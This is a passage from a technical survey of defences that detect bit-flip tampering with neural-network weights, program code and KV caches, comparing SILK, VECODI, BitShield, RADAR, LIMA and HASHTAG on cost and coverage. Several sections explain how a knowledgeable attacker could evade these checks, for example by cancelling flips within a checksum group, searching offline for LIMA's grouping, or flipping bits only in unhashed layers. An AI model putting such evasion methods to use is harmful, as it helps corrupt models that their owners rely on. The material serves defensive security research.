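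The choice of low-impact flips reveals a little about the secret selections, so the chip does not rely on a unit's own check alone. In tests, an attacker who exploited this gained up to 9 of the 36 bits. The next unit's check is safer because a change to the first unit makes that check unpredictable.

SILK locks the key after 64 failures. With one more unit, the chance that altered weights enter the computation before then is at most about 1 in 2³⁰. The chance that a result based on them leaves the chip is about 1 in 2¹²². If the segment's tag fails, the chip discards the pending results, so nothing outside the chip needs to be undone.

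A damaged bit that stays in memory fails the check on every read. Unless the software reloads the weights promptly, a single fault could reach the limit of 64 failures and lock the key before a language model has generated 64 more words. SILK does not try to prevent attacks that only stop the model from working.

#### Costs

Qi and colleagues simulated the circuit in detail and estimated its size and energy use, but did not build a chip. SILK added 0.41% to the time needed to read all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, at 4 bytes per cycle. A comparable design with separate short MACs for every 256 bytes and a longer tag for each segment added 1.95%.

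Their worst-case tests show the block-size trade-off more clearly:

| Design | Separate tags, as share of 4-bit weights | Buffer per data stream | Added time | Chance of computing with altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC for every 256 bytes | 3.1% | 0.25 KB | 6.1% | 2⁻⁵⁸ |
| MAC for every 512 bytes | 1.6% | 0.5 KB | 4.4% | 2⁻⁵⁸ |
| SILK, waiting for one further unit | 0.2% | 1 KB | 2.4% | 2⁻³⁰ |
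| SILK, waiting for two further units | 0.2% | 1.5 KB | 3.2% | 2⁻⁶¹ |
| SILK, waiting for four further units | 0.2% | 2.5 KB | 4.6% | 2⁻¹²² |
| One MAC per segment, checked before use | 0.2% | 32 KB | 3.1% | 2⁻¹²² |

At the strictest setting, the ordinary segment MAC is faster than SILK but needs about 13 times as much buffer memory. The figure for the segment MAC also assumes its tags always arrive in time.

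SILK's checking circuit and its memory take up about a quarter of the area of the small test accelerator, which is a lot for a cheap edge chip. The design also depends on reading weights in order, because each check builds on the previous units. Fetching a random 512-byte piece of a weight file meant transferring 8.7 times as much data as requested and took 5.3 times as long as with a MAC for every 256 bytes. Language models seldom incur this overhead because they read nearly all their data in order.

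#### Effect on model quality

A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible levels, and changing its lowest bit moves it by one level, so embedding checks carelessly harms the model. The researchers measured this harm with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. On TinyLlama, a small language model, putting the checks in fixed positions raised perplexity by 29.5%, while choosing the least harmful bits raised it by 0.45%.

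SILK cut it further, to 0.07%, by embedding the checks during quantisation. It uses GPTQ, which rounds weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error, so the later weights can also compensate for the flipped bits. Across the 4-bit models, perplexity rose by less than 0.4% on average, and average accuracy on six question-answering tasks changed by no more than 1.4 points.

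The embedding depends on the key, and the security analysis assumes a separate key for each device, so each device would hold slightly different weights. A hash check at loading would then need a separate reference value for each copy. Preparing a copy takes about twice as long as ordinary GPTQ.

SILK detects damage but does not repair it. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) also hides keyed information in low-order bits, but uses an error-correcting code that can restore the original values. After 500 chosen bit flips cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1%, SANAI brought it back to 94.9%. However, it normally protects only the high-order bits of the most sensitive layers, and has room to protect at most about 48% of a model's weights. Its analysis also assumes that the layers holding the repair information stay intact. SILK is the better fit for an owner who needs to know that every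 bit is correct.

### Hash once, then lock the memory

SILK needs a new chip and ModelShield needs a GPU, but *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) uses a microcontroller already on sale, an ARM Cortex-M33 running at 110 MHz with 256 KB of working memory. The chip has TrustZone-M, a TEE that divides it into a protected Secure World and a Normal World for everything else.

In VECODI, a small program in the Secure World hashes the inference code and the stored model once, when it sets up a session, rather than for every inference. It compares the result with a protected reference value, then closes the memory that holds them to the rest of the software. For each inference, it opens the memory, turns off interrupts so that no other program can run, lets the model finish, and closes the memory again. It can also sign a proof that this code and model produced this output, which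 a remote verifier can check without seeing private input such as the camera image.

The test model was a 76 KB image classifier. Setting up the session, including the hash and the decryption of half the model, took 77 ms. Each inference took 1,161.76 ms, 0.83 ms (0.07%) longer than on a system without the memory protection.

The 0.07% excludes most of the time that verifiable inference adds. Signing the proof took another 230 ms, which the researchers exclude because their comparison system would also have to sign its results. Both systems also check a signature on each request. A separate operation that mainly checks one signature took 457 ms, so checking the request's signature probably accounts for a large part of the 1,161 ms. With the signatures, each verified result may take roughly twice as long as simply running the classifier. Kiri and colleagues suggest shared secret keys as a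 faster alternative, but then anyone able to verify a proof could also forge one.

Locking the memory stops other software from changing the model, but it doesn't stop physical faults, which VECODI excludes from its threat model. If a bit flips after the session starts, the device will compute with the wrong weight and sign a valid proof of the result. Hashing the model again before each inference would catch most such flips. Hashing 76 KB at 2 MB/s, the speed assumed for a 100 MHz microcontroller, would take about 38 ms, or 3% of the measured inference time.

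### Changes to the program code

VECODI hashes the inference code along with the model, which matters because flipping a single bit of the code can be enough to ruin the model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues studied models that a compiler had turned into standalone programs, a common way to run them on phones and embedded boards. They flipped every bit of the code in 13 such programs, one at a time. On average, 2.88% of the flips reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

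In one example, flipping a single bit changed a copy instruction to a return instruction, so the function ended early and the program skipped the rest of the calculation. A flip like this can also make the program skip the integrity check. Hashing every weight doesn't help if the program never compares the result with the reference value.

The BitShield defence has two parts. The first computes a checksum of the code before every layer and stops the program if the code has changed. The second looks for unusual behaviour at the end of the network. It calculates how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to turn the prediction into a random guess, and raises an alarm if the result falls outside the range seen in training. The compiler scrambles the numbers for this second test with the correct code checksum, and the program unscrambles them with the checksum it computes at run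 time. If an attacker changes the code, the numbers come out wrong and the second test will probably raise an alarm, even if the attacker has made the program skip the checksum comparison.

BitShield stopped 97.51% of simulated attacks, averaged over three attackers. Two flipped bits in the code and never succeeded, and the third flipped bits in the weights and succeeded 7.48% of the time. That rate rose to 15.29% when the third attacker avoided more of the bits that BitShield's test is sensitive to. In nearly half of the code attacks, the attacker found no usable bits to flip. An attack counted as successful only if it lowered accuracy by at least 3%, so the 97.51% figure does not show how often BitShield would catch changes with smaller effects.

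BitShield added 2.47% to inference time on average and 8.22% in the worst case on a 32-core AMD desktop processor. It reads all of the code but checks the weights only through their effect on the output. An owner who wants full coverage could combine its code check with a hash of every weight. Including the code would add little computation because the code is small (43 KB in one of the ResNet50 programs).

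### Activations and caches

Activations depend on the input, so the owner can't publish a reference value for them. The device has to create one when it writes the activations to memory and check it when it reads them back.

Chen and colleagues left activations out of BitShield, reasoning that each new input overwrites them and an attacker would have to start again. This is reasonable for image classifiers, but language models store intermediate results from earlier text in a key-value (KV) cache, and a server may reuse them for many requests that begin with the same instructions.

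In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) used software to flip single bits in shared cache blocks. For 13 of the 16 bit positions in each number, the model almost always kept writing coherent text, but its answers often changed, in one case from "Helium" to "Oxygen". The error affected only requests that shared the damaged block, and its effect did not fade over time. Hashing the weights would not have detected it. The server never rewrites shared blocks while they are in use, so the researchers propose verifying a checksum before each batch of requests. Nobody has yet shown that a real Rowhammer attack can hit a chosen place in the cache.

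SILK protects activations and caches as well as weights. It can't search for harmless changes to activations and caches in advance, so it uses spare codes where it can. In its 8-bit format, for example, the value −128 is unused, so the chip can write a zero as either 0 or −128 and store one check bit in the choice. If a unit has too few zeros, SILK overwrites the lowest bits of other values. It also records on the chip how far each cache has grown, so an attacker can't replace a cache with an older version.

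In simulation at 4 bytes per cycle, this added 0.56% to the time for the part of the model that reads the cache. With an 8-bit cache, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 900 questions per model.

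## Short checksums over groups of weights: RADAR and LIMA

Most devices have neither SILK's checking circuit nor the time to hash every weight at every use. RADAR (Li et al., 2021) still reads every weight, but it replaces the hash with simple addition and keeps only two bits of the result for each group of weights. The check can be this simple because it targets flips of a weight's top bit, which the strongest attack known at the time almost always used. RADAR detects these flips reliably but misses many smaller changes.

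RADAR checks each chunk of weights when it arrives in the processor's cache, just before the processor uses it. This avoids the second full read that ModelShield needs and leaves an attacker almost no time to change a weight after it is checked and before it is used. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who flips bits in main memory with Rowhammer but cannot reach the on-chip memory that holds the reference signatures.

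### A two-bit signature

RADAR divides each layer into groups and adds up the weights in each group to get a sum, M. The signature consists of two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. The results are two neighbouring bits of M in binary, so a processor can read them without dividing.

For example, a group with weights 5, −3, 10 and 7 has a sum of 19. Both divisions round down to 0, so the signature is 00. The table shows what happens when some of the weights' bits flip.

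| Flipped bits | New weights | New sum | Signature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top bit of 5 | −123, −3, 10, 7 | −109 | 11 | Detected |
| Top bits of 5 and 10 | −123, −3, −118, 7 | −237 | 10 | Detected |
| Top bits of 5 and −3 | −123, 125, 10, 7 | 19 | 00 | Missed |
| Lowest bit of 5 | 4, −3, 10, 7 | 18 | 00 | Missed |

Flipping one top bit shifts the sum by 128, which always changes S_B. Two top-bit flips in the same direction shift it by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, leaving the signature unchanged. Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, also criticise checksums for missing certain even numbers of flips.

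RADAR detects a smaller change only if the change pushes the sum past a multiple of 128. A flip in the second-highest bit shifts the sum by 64, so it crosses a multiple about half the time. The chance halves with each lower bit, down to 1 in 128 for the lowest. The average chance of detecting a single random flip across all eight bits is about 25%. That makes RADAR a poor detector of isolated memory faults, although most of the faults it misses change a weight only slightly.

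It is much better at detecting changes that affect many weights. Suppose fine-tuning ResNet-18 moves one weight in ten up or down by one step at random. With groups of 512 weights, the model has about 23,000 groups, and around a thousand of them would have a new signature. Replacing the model with a different one would change about three quarters of the signatures.

The formula suits only 8-bit weights. Flipping any of the upper 23 bits of a 32-bit bias changes the bias by a multiple of 512, and adding a multiple of 512 to M leaves both signature bits unchanged. Biases therefore need a separate check. So do the model's calculations, because an attacker can disrupt activation functions with a laser without changing the weights. *MAED* (Ahmadi, Aghapour and colleagues, 2026) checks these functions.

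### The secret mask and the interleaving

Li and colleagues add two features to make it harder to arrange bit flips that cancel out in the sum. One is a secret 16-bit key for each layer, which determines whether each weight is added or subtracted.

Suppose the key reverses the signs of the second and fourth weights in the example. The sum becomes 5 + 3 + 10 − 7 = 11, with signature 00. Flipping the top bits of 5 and −3 now lowers the sum by 256, to −245. The signature changes to 10, so RADAR detects the flips it missed before. However, flipping the top bits of 5 and 7 now leaves the sum at 11, so RADAR misses a pair that it would have detected without the mask.

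So the mask hides from the attacker which pairs of flips cancel, though it doesn't reduce the number of such pairs. If an attacker who doesn't know the key places two opposite flips in the same group, the chance of detection is about 50%, compared with zero without the mask. But the mask also weakens protection against attackers who know nothing about RADAR, because they tend to flip bits in the same direction. Nearly all the top-bit flips in the ResNet-18 attacks went from 1 to 0. The plain sum detects two such flips in one group, but with the mask about half of these pairs cancel.

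A 16-bit key also has to repeat 32 times to cover a group of 512 weights. If it repeats in order, any two weights 16 places apart in the group get the same sign, so opposite flips in them cancel out in the checksum, whatever the key is.

The other feature, interleaving, makes it harder to place two flips in the same group. RADAR builds each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer. With 128 weights in groups of 16, for example, the first group might take positions 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120. The spacing can be secret and differ from layer to layer.

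Interleaving helps even against attackers who know nothing about the groups, because their flips tend to cluster. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 4,200 groups of 64 weights. If ten flips landed at random, two would share a group only about 1% of the time. But in tests without interleaving, RADAR detected only about seven of the ten flips at this group size.

Neither feature helps detect a weight changing from 5 to 4, because the change is just as small when its sign is reversed or the weight is in a different group. A longer signature helps a little. Adding ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2 as a third bit guarantees that RADAR detects a single flip in the second-highest bit, but it increases signature storage by 50%.

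Li and colleagues consider a two-bit signature sufficient in most cases, because an attacker who avoids the top bit has to flip more bits. On ResNet-20, it took about 30 flips in the second-highest bit to do as much damage as 10 in the top bit. If RADAR detects each of 30 scattered flips half the time, the chance of missing them all is about one in a billion, so the argument is good for ResNet-20. It is much weaker for the language models in the SBFA experiments, because a single flip was enough to ruin many of them, and a two-bit signature misses a single flip in the second-highest bit about half the time.

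### Detection in tests

Li and colleagues ran 100 attacks of 10 bit flips each on ResNet-20 and another 100 on ResNet-18. On ResNet-18, with interleaved groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the 10 flips. Most of the misses were probably flips below the top bit, which made up 87 of the 1,000 flips. If all 87 were in the second-highest bit, RADAR would be expected to miss about 44 of them, and it missed about 40 flips in total.

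RADAR also tests an attacker who knows about the checksum but not the key or the interleaving spacing. The attacker adds ten flips to a ten-flip attack on ResNet-20, in directions meant to cancel the original flips in the checksum. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving, but with it RADAR detected about the same share of flips as in an ordinary attack.

To estimate how often a whole attack escapes detection, the RADAR paper simulated a million rounds of ten random top-bit flips in a layer of 512 weights. RADAR missed every flip in about one round in 100,000 with groups of 32, and one in a million with groups of 16. The second rate is imprecise because it rests on roughly one miss. The simulation also flipped bits at random, whereas real attackers choose which bits to flip.

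*Crossfire* (Kummer, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) independently tested RADAR on graph neural networks, which process data made up of linked points, in this case atoms joined by bonds in molecules. The networks were attacked with 5 to 55 flips on six datasets, and RADAR used groups of 16 weights. It detected every attack, but the share of individual flips it detected varied widely. Against the standard attack, it detected 97% to 99% of flips on five datasets and 69% on the other. Against an attack designed for graph networks, it detected 63% to 95%. The 96% on ResNet-18 is therefore not a general detection rate for single flips.

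### Time and storage

The running times come from gem5, a hardware simulator. Li and colleagues simulated eight ARM Cortex-M4F cores at 1 GHz, although real chips with this microcontroller core usually run much slower. They compared RADAR with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a common checksum that treats the data as one long binary number and keeps the remainder from a special kind of division.

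| | ResNet-20, groups of 8 | ResNet-18, groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference without a check | 66.3 ms | 3.268 s |
| Time added by RADAR without interleaving | 2.4 ms (3.56%) | 0.019 s (0.58%) |
| Time added by RADAR with interleaving | 3.5 ms (5.27%) | 0.060 s (1.83%) |
| Time added by CRC | 17.9 ms (27%) | 0.317 s (9.7%) |
| Storage for RADAR | 8.2 KB | 5.6 KB |
| Storage for CRC | 28.7 KB | 36.4 KB |

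The paper's headline overhead of less than 1% excludes interleaving, which accounts for about two thirds of the added time on ResNet-18. These percentages depend on how fast the device runs the model. If better software made inference three times faster and the check took as long as before, an overhead of 1.83% would become about 5.5%. Processing several images together lowers the overhead, as it does with ModelShield.

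The CRC takes more time and storage but also detects more changes. The version in this comparison keeps 13 bits for each group of 512 weights. It always detects any one or two flipped bits, and would have detected both changes that RADAR missed in the worked example. Limiting the CRC to the top bits saves almost nothing, since it still takes 0.315 seconds and 28 KB. Many microcontrollers have a built-in CRC circuit, which could make the check much faster than in this simulation.

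A full cryptographic hash is another alternative. At the 50 cycles per byte assumed earlier for SHA-256 on a microcontroller, one of the simulated cores would need about 0.6 seconds to hash ResNet-18, ten times as long as RADAR's check. A Merkle tree spread evenly over all eight cores could reduce that to under 0.1 seconds, so by this rough estimate RADAR is only slightly faster than a parallel hash on such a processor. RADAR also needs more storage, with 5.6 KB of signatures compared with 32 bytes for a SHA-256 digest of the whole model, but its signatures can be used to locate the damage.

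### Setting damaged groups to zero

A signature mismatch shows which group of weights has changed, so RADAR can set all the weights in that group to zero. The device can then keep running without waiting to download a clean copy. Most weights are small, so zeroing them usually does less harm than leaving one huge wrong value among them.

In the ResNet-18 tests, ten flips cut accuracy to 0.18%. Zeroing the flagged groups raised it to 60.69% with groups of 512 weights, and to 66.33% with groups of 128, which need four times as much storage. The abstract gives a recovered accuracy above 69%, which the paper's detailed results don't support. With groups of 512, ten flips can cause at most 5,120 weights to be zeroed, less than 0.05% of the model, yet accuracy remained nine points below the original. Some of that loss may come from flips that RADAR missed.

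Zeroing can also fail to restore the model's performance. On one of the six molecule datasets, the attack designed for graph networks lowered the model's score from 0.71 to 0.53, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zeroing raised it only to 0.58.

Even when accuracy recovers, the device is running a model that its owner never released. In the tests by Kummer and colleagues, zeroing never restored the original weights. Their own design, Crossfire, tries to do so. It stores a short hash of the sum of every row and column in a layer's table of weights. If one weight changes, its row and its column both fail the check, which shows exactly where it is. Crossfire then tries three repairs:

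- If the weight belongs to a small set that the owner expects attackers to target, it copies the original value from protected storage.
- If the value is outside the normal range for the layer, it clears the highest bits until the value fits.
- If neither works, it sets the weight to zero.

Before release, the owner sets the smallest 75% of the weights to zero, so zero is often the correct value. A separate hash of each layer shows whether the repair was exact or the device needs a fresh copy. Crossfire restored the exact weights in 18% to 95% of runs, depending on the dataset and the attack.

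### LIMA: a checksum inside the weights

RADAR's storage grows as the groups get smaller. With groups of nine weights, ResNet-18 would need about 325 KB of protected memory for its signatures. Hosseini, Liu and colleagues avoid this in *Safeguarding the Intelligence of Neural Networks with Built-in Light-weight Integrity MArks (LIMA)* by storing the check in the weights themselves.

Before release, the owner adjusts the weights so that the two highest bits of each group's sum equal its two lowest bits. LIMA keeps only the lowest eight bits of the sum. The example group of 5, −3, 10 and 7 has the sum 19, or 00010011 in binary, so its two highest bits are 00 and its two lowest are 11. Changing the weight 10 to 11 raises the sum to 20, or 00010100, which makes both pairs 00. No group needs more than two such changes, each of one step.

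The device can check a layer with the operations it uses for inference. A layer multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, so an input of 1 for every weight in a group and 0 elsewhere produces the group's sum. Software reads this sum from the layer's output and compares the bits. The device runs these test inputs between inferences, so a bit that flips after a check can affect results until the next one. Hosseini and colleagues do not report how long a round of checks takes.

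They tested three 8-bit image classifiers, running 20 attacks for each model and group size.

| Weights per group | ResNet-18 weights changed | ResNet-18 accuracy (69.22% before) | Flips detected, GoogLeNet | Flips detected, ResNet-18 | Flips detected, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 11% | 69.12% | 99.5% | 90.2% | 78.3% |
| 32–49 | 2.8% | 69.13% | 87.7% | 77.5% | 78.0% |
| 128–147 | 0.7% | 69.16% | 86.8% | 70.5% | 73.2% |

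Embedding the marks reduced accuracy by at most 0.42 points, on GoogLeNet with the smallest groups. LIMA detected all 180 attacks, although it missed up to 30% of the individual flips. It also detected all 60 attacks that aimed to make ResNet-18 mistake one kind of object for another.

LIMA can use small groups without extra storage, which can limit the damage from zeroing. With the smallest groups, zeroing restored ResNet-18's accuracy to as much as 68.96%, compared with 66.33% for RADAR with groups of 128.

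### What each checksum misses

The size of the change determines whether these checks detect a single flipped bit. The chances below follow from the formulas, assuming the group sums are evenly spread.

| Flipped bit | Change in the weight | RADAR, two bits | RADAR, three bits | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b₇ (top) | 128 | Certain | Certain | Certain |
| b₆ | 64 | 1/2 | Certain | Certain |
| b₅ | 32 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
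| b₄ | 16 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| b₃ | 8 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| b₂ | 4 | 1/32 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| b₁ | 2 | 1/64 | 1/32 | Certain |
| b₀ (lowest) | 1 | 1/128 | 1/64 | 63/64 |
| Average | | 25% | 37% | 62% |

LIMA detects most flips in the lowest two bits because these flips change one side of the comparison. In the adjusted example, turning 5 into 4 lowers the sum from 20 to 19, and the pairs no longer match. Hosseini and colleagues want to detect attacks, so they treat an alarm caused by a random fault as a possible false positive, but that alarm is correct for an owner who wants the exact released model.

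LIMA is weaker than RADAR when two flips fall in the same group. Two top-bit flips shift the sum by 0 or 256, depending on their directions, and neither shift changes an 8-bit sum, so LIMA misses every such pair. These misses probably explain much of the drop in detected flips as groups get larger.

LIMA can also miss changes to a single weight. Flipping the top bit and the second-lowest bit of 5 gives −121, which changes the sum to −106, or 10010110 in binary. The highest and lowest pairs of bits are now both 10, so the check passes. This works for most weights, and because both bits are in the same weight, the attacker doesn't need to know how LIMA groups them. With Rowhammer, however, the attacker would have to find a byte in which exactly those two bits can flip.

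### Attackers who know about LIMA

Hosseini and colleagues tested three ways to get past LIMA on ResNet-18, assuming the attacker knew the groups fully. The attacker could avoid the top two bits, pair each flip with an opposite flip in the same group, or pair each top-bit flip with a matching low-bit flip. The researchers limited the number of flips per memory page because precise Rowhammer attacks have a similar limit.

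With one flip allowed per page, none of the attack methods reduced the model to guessing. With two flips per page and large groups, both pairing methods did so without being detected. They needed about 252 and 105 flips, compared with 14 for an ordinary attack on the unprotected model. The attack that avoided the top two bits also ruined the model, but LIMA detected it because the smaller changes added up and changed the top bits of some sums.

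The results for failed attacks overstate how well LIMA works. An attack counted as successful only if it reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing. Some attacks counted as failures had reduced it to around 0.4% or 0.5%, which made the model useless.

Keeping LIMA's groups secret provides little protection against an attacker who has the weights. For a layer with 2.36 million weights and groups of 144, the scheme allows about 340 million groupings. The attacker can test these offline, because the correct grouping satisfies the rule in every group, while a wrong one satisfies it in only about a quarter of them. An ordinary PC could finish the search in hours at most. RADAR doesn't have this weakness as long as its signatures stay secret, because the attacker can't check a guess without them.

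A dishonest host or an attacker with root access can defeat LIMA even more easily, by changing the model in any way and then running LIMA's embedding procedure again to produce valid marks. These marks pass the check because LIMA has no reference value outside the model to compare them with.

The checking circuit in SANAI, which hides an error-correcting code in the weights, closes many of the smaller gaps in coverage. For every 16 weights, Rahaman and colleagues compute 14 check bits from the top seven bits of each weight and store them in the lowest bit of 14 of those weights. The code covers 126 of the block's 128 bits and detects any combination of up to four flips among them. In an accelerator design that was synthesised but not built, the circuit added 0.41% to the chip's area and no delay.

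SANAI also scrambles the check bits with a secret key, but this doesn't stop someone who knows the code, because flipping a given weight bit always requires flipping the same check bits to compensate, whatever the key is. An attacker would still need at least five precisely placed flips within 16 bytes, which is very difficult with Rowhammer but easy for anyone who can write to the memory directly.

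## Checking only selected layers or marks: HASHTAG and DeepAttest

RADAR and LIMA read every weight and save effort by keeping very little information about each group. HASHTAG, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar published in 2021, saves effort by reading only the few layers an attacker is most likely to choose. It detects any change to a single weight in those layers, however small, but it misses changes in the others.

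This design assumes an attacker who flips bits with Rowhammer and tries to do as much damage as possible with few flips. The attacker knows the model, the hash function and which layers the device hashes, but not the stored hashes or the secret order in which the program reads the weights.

### The Pearson hash

HASHTAG reduces each chosen layer to a single byte with the Pearson hash, a simple non-cryptographic hash for small processors. It uses a table, T, that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order, each exactly once. The program goes through the weights one at a time and updates a running hash:

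new hash = T[old hash ⊕ weight]

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The value computed after the last weight is the layer's hash.

In a simplified version with two-bit numbers, suppose T turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 0, 3 and 1 respectively, and the running hash starts at 0.

| Weights | Hash after first weight | After second | After third | Result |
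|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (original) | 0 | 1 | 1 | Reference value |
| 0, 3, 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Detected |
| 0, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Missed |

In the second row, only the first weight has changed. Two different running hashes stay different when the program combines them with the same weight and looks up the results in T, because T gives a different output for each input. The unchanged weights that follow therefore can't bring the hash back to its original value. This holds for a change of any size, including several flipped bits in the same weight, which LIMA can miss.

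In the third row, a second changed weight cancels the effect of the first. Only one of the second weight's possible values does this, so with full bytes the chance is about 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested this figure by making between 2 and 16 random changes to a stream of 1,000 values. The share of changes the hash missed settled at 0.4% in every case.

An attack that changes several weights in each of n hashed layers escapes only if all n hashes happen to match. The chance of this is (1/256)ⁿ, so the chance of detecting the attack is 1 − (1/256)ⁿ, or 99.6% for one layer and 99.998% for two. The paper mistakenly presents (1/256)ⁿ as a lower bound on detection.

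A one-byte hash is enough against an attacker who flips a few bits and can't predict the hash, but it is far too short against one who can rewrite the weights freely and see whether the change is detected. After changing a hashed layer in any way, the second attacker can try all 256 values of one more weight, and exactly one will restore the correct hash. This works without knowing the table or the secret order. Repeating the hash with several tables gives a longer result but takes proportionally more computation.

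### Choosing the layers

To rank the layers, HASHTAG estimates how much damage an attacker could do by changing each weight. It measures damage with the loss, L, which rises as the model's predictions get worse. Because most bit flips in the standard attack change a weight's sign, it estimates how much L would change if a weight p became −p.

Testing millions of weights one by one would take too long. The method instead uses the gradient, ∂L/∂p, which is the rate at which the loss changes as p changes. Going from p to −p is a change of 2p, so the loss changes by roughly 2p × ∂L/∂p. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives the sensitivity score:

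S(p) = (p × ∂L/∂p)²

A layer's score is the average of its five highest weight scores. Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose five because, on average, the attack flipped at most about five bits in any one layer. The owner needs a small set of example images (20 per class in the tests) to calculate the gradients, but doesn't have to retrain the model.

The score roughly models a bit flip as a change of sign, but flipping the top bit of 5 gives −123, not −5. A weight close to zero therefore gets a low score even though the flip moves it by 128 steps, and small weights were the attack's usual targets in the RADAR experiments. However, the scores only have to rank whole layers, and they did this well enough on ResNet-20, where the two highest-ranked layers were also the two that the attack hit most often.

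### Results on six image models

The tests ran 50 attacks on each of six 8-bit image classifiers. Each attack flipped bits until the model was no better than guessing. The times come from a Jetson TX2, an embedded board with an ARM processor and a small NVIDIA GPU. The fourth column gives the smallest number of hashed layers that detected all the attacks.

| Model | Layers | Average flips per attack | Hashed layers for 100% detection | Time for check | Share of GPU inference time |
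|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 0.1 ms | 0.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.1 ms | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 1.3 ms | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.7 ms | 0.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 1.8 ms | 0.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 ms | 0.1% |

There were no false positives. Each hashed layer needs 257 bytes of protected memory, 1 byte for the hash and 256 for its table, so even MobileNetV2 needs only about 1.3 KB.

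MobileNetV2 is the hardest case because an attacker needs only three flips and can put them in any of 53 layers. If the flips landed in random layers, hashing five random layers would detect about 26% of attacks. Hashing the layers chosen by the ranking detected about 96% of attacks with three layers and 100% with five.

The 100% detection rates are less certain than they look. The researchers chose the number of layers at which detection reached 100%, apparently using the same attacks on which they then reported the result. Also, even with no misses in fifty attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. An owner would be safer hashing a few more layers than the number in the table.

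The times are short because HASHTAG reads so little of the model. Each step of the Pearson hash has to wait for the previous one and takes perhaps five clock cycles on this processor. At 2 GHz, one core would hash about 280 KB in 0.7 ms, or roughly 2% of ResNet-18.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar compare HASHTAG with weight-encoding detection (WED), an earlier scheme that Liu, Wen and Wang proposed in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (2020). WED also checks only sensitive weights, but it tries to distinguish attacks from random flips that do little harm by what the changes look like, and it can misjudge them. On ResNet-20, WED detected 96% of attacks with 12% false positives and used 47 KB of storage, compared with 0.5 KB for HASHTAG. On ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2, it detected every attack, with false-positive rates of 4% and 6% respectively.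 An owner who wants the exact released model would also count every flip that WED ignores as a miss.

### Is HASHTAG 175 times faster than RADAR?

The HASHTAG paper claims a running time 175 to 183 times shorter than RADAR's. For this comparison, the researchers hashed enough layers to cover every flip in their attacks and divided RADAR's percentage overhead by HASHTAG's. The two percentages come from different hardware and are relative to very different inference times.

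| | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference time in RADAR's simulation | 66.3 ms | 3.268 s |
| Time added by RADAR | 3.5 ms (5.27%) | 60 ms (1.83%) |
| CPU inference time in HASHTAG's tests | 661.8 ms | 20.9 s |
| Time added by HASHTAG | about 0.2 ms (0.03%) | about 2 ms (0.01%) |
| Layers HASHTAG reads | 8 of 20 | 7 of 21 |
| Ratio of the percentages | 175 | 183 |
| Ratio of the added times | about 18 | about 30 |

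HASHTAG ran on a more powerful processor than the microcontroller cores that Li and colleagues simulated, but inference still took six to ten times as long, probably because the software was poorly suited to the processor. This slow inference made HASHTAG's percentage overhead look small. The Jetson's GPU runs ResNet-18 in 198.5 ms, and HASHTAG's 2 ms is about 1% of that, compared with RADAR's overhead of 1.83%.

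Comparing the added times directly removes the effect of the slow baselines, but not the differences in hardware and coverage. HASHTAG is fast mainly because it reads only seven or eight layers, while RADAR reads every weight. At five cycles per byte, a Pearson hash of all 12 MB of ResNet-18 would take about 30 ms on the Jetson's processor, within a factor of two of RADAR's time on weaker simulated cores.

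### Changes outside the hashed layers

HASHTAG's detection rate applies to an attacker who doesn't try to avoid the hashed layers. Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but their tests used the standard attack, which isn't designed to avoid them. When two of ResNet-18's 21 layers are hashed, an attacker can flip any number of bits in the other 19 without HASHTAG detecting the change.

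An attacker who avoids the hashed layers may need some extra flips, but that probably wouldn't stop him, because the comparison with RADAR shows that the standard attack already finds useful bits in other layers. In ResNet-18, checking two layers was enough to detect every attack, but covering all the flips took seven. The single-flip attacks on language models are an even greater problem, since they need only one damaging bit in an unhashed layer.

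HASHTAG also misses random memory faults outside the hashed layers and fine-tuning that changes only the other layers. A random fault is no more likely to hit a hashed layer than any other data of the same size, so if HASHTAG really reads about 2% of ResNet-18, it detects about 2% of single random flips in the weights, compared with about 25% for RADAR.

### Checking random blocks

A device can read just as little on each occasion without leaving any weights permanently unchecked, by choosing different blocks at random every time. Suppose it hashes a fresh random 5% of the blocks in each round. If one block has changed, each round has a 5% chance of finding it. The chance of finding it within r rounds is:

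1 − 0.95ʳ

The chance of detection reaches about 40% after 10 rounds, 64% after 20 and 95% after 59. With ten altered blocks, six rounds are enough for a 95% chance.

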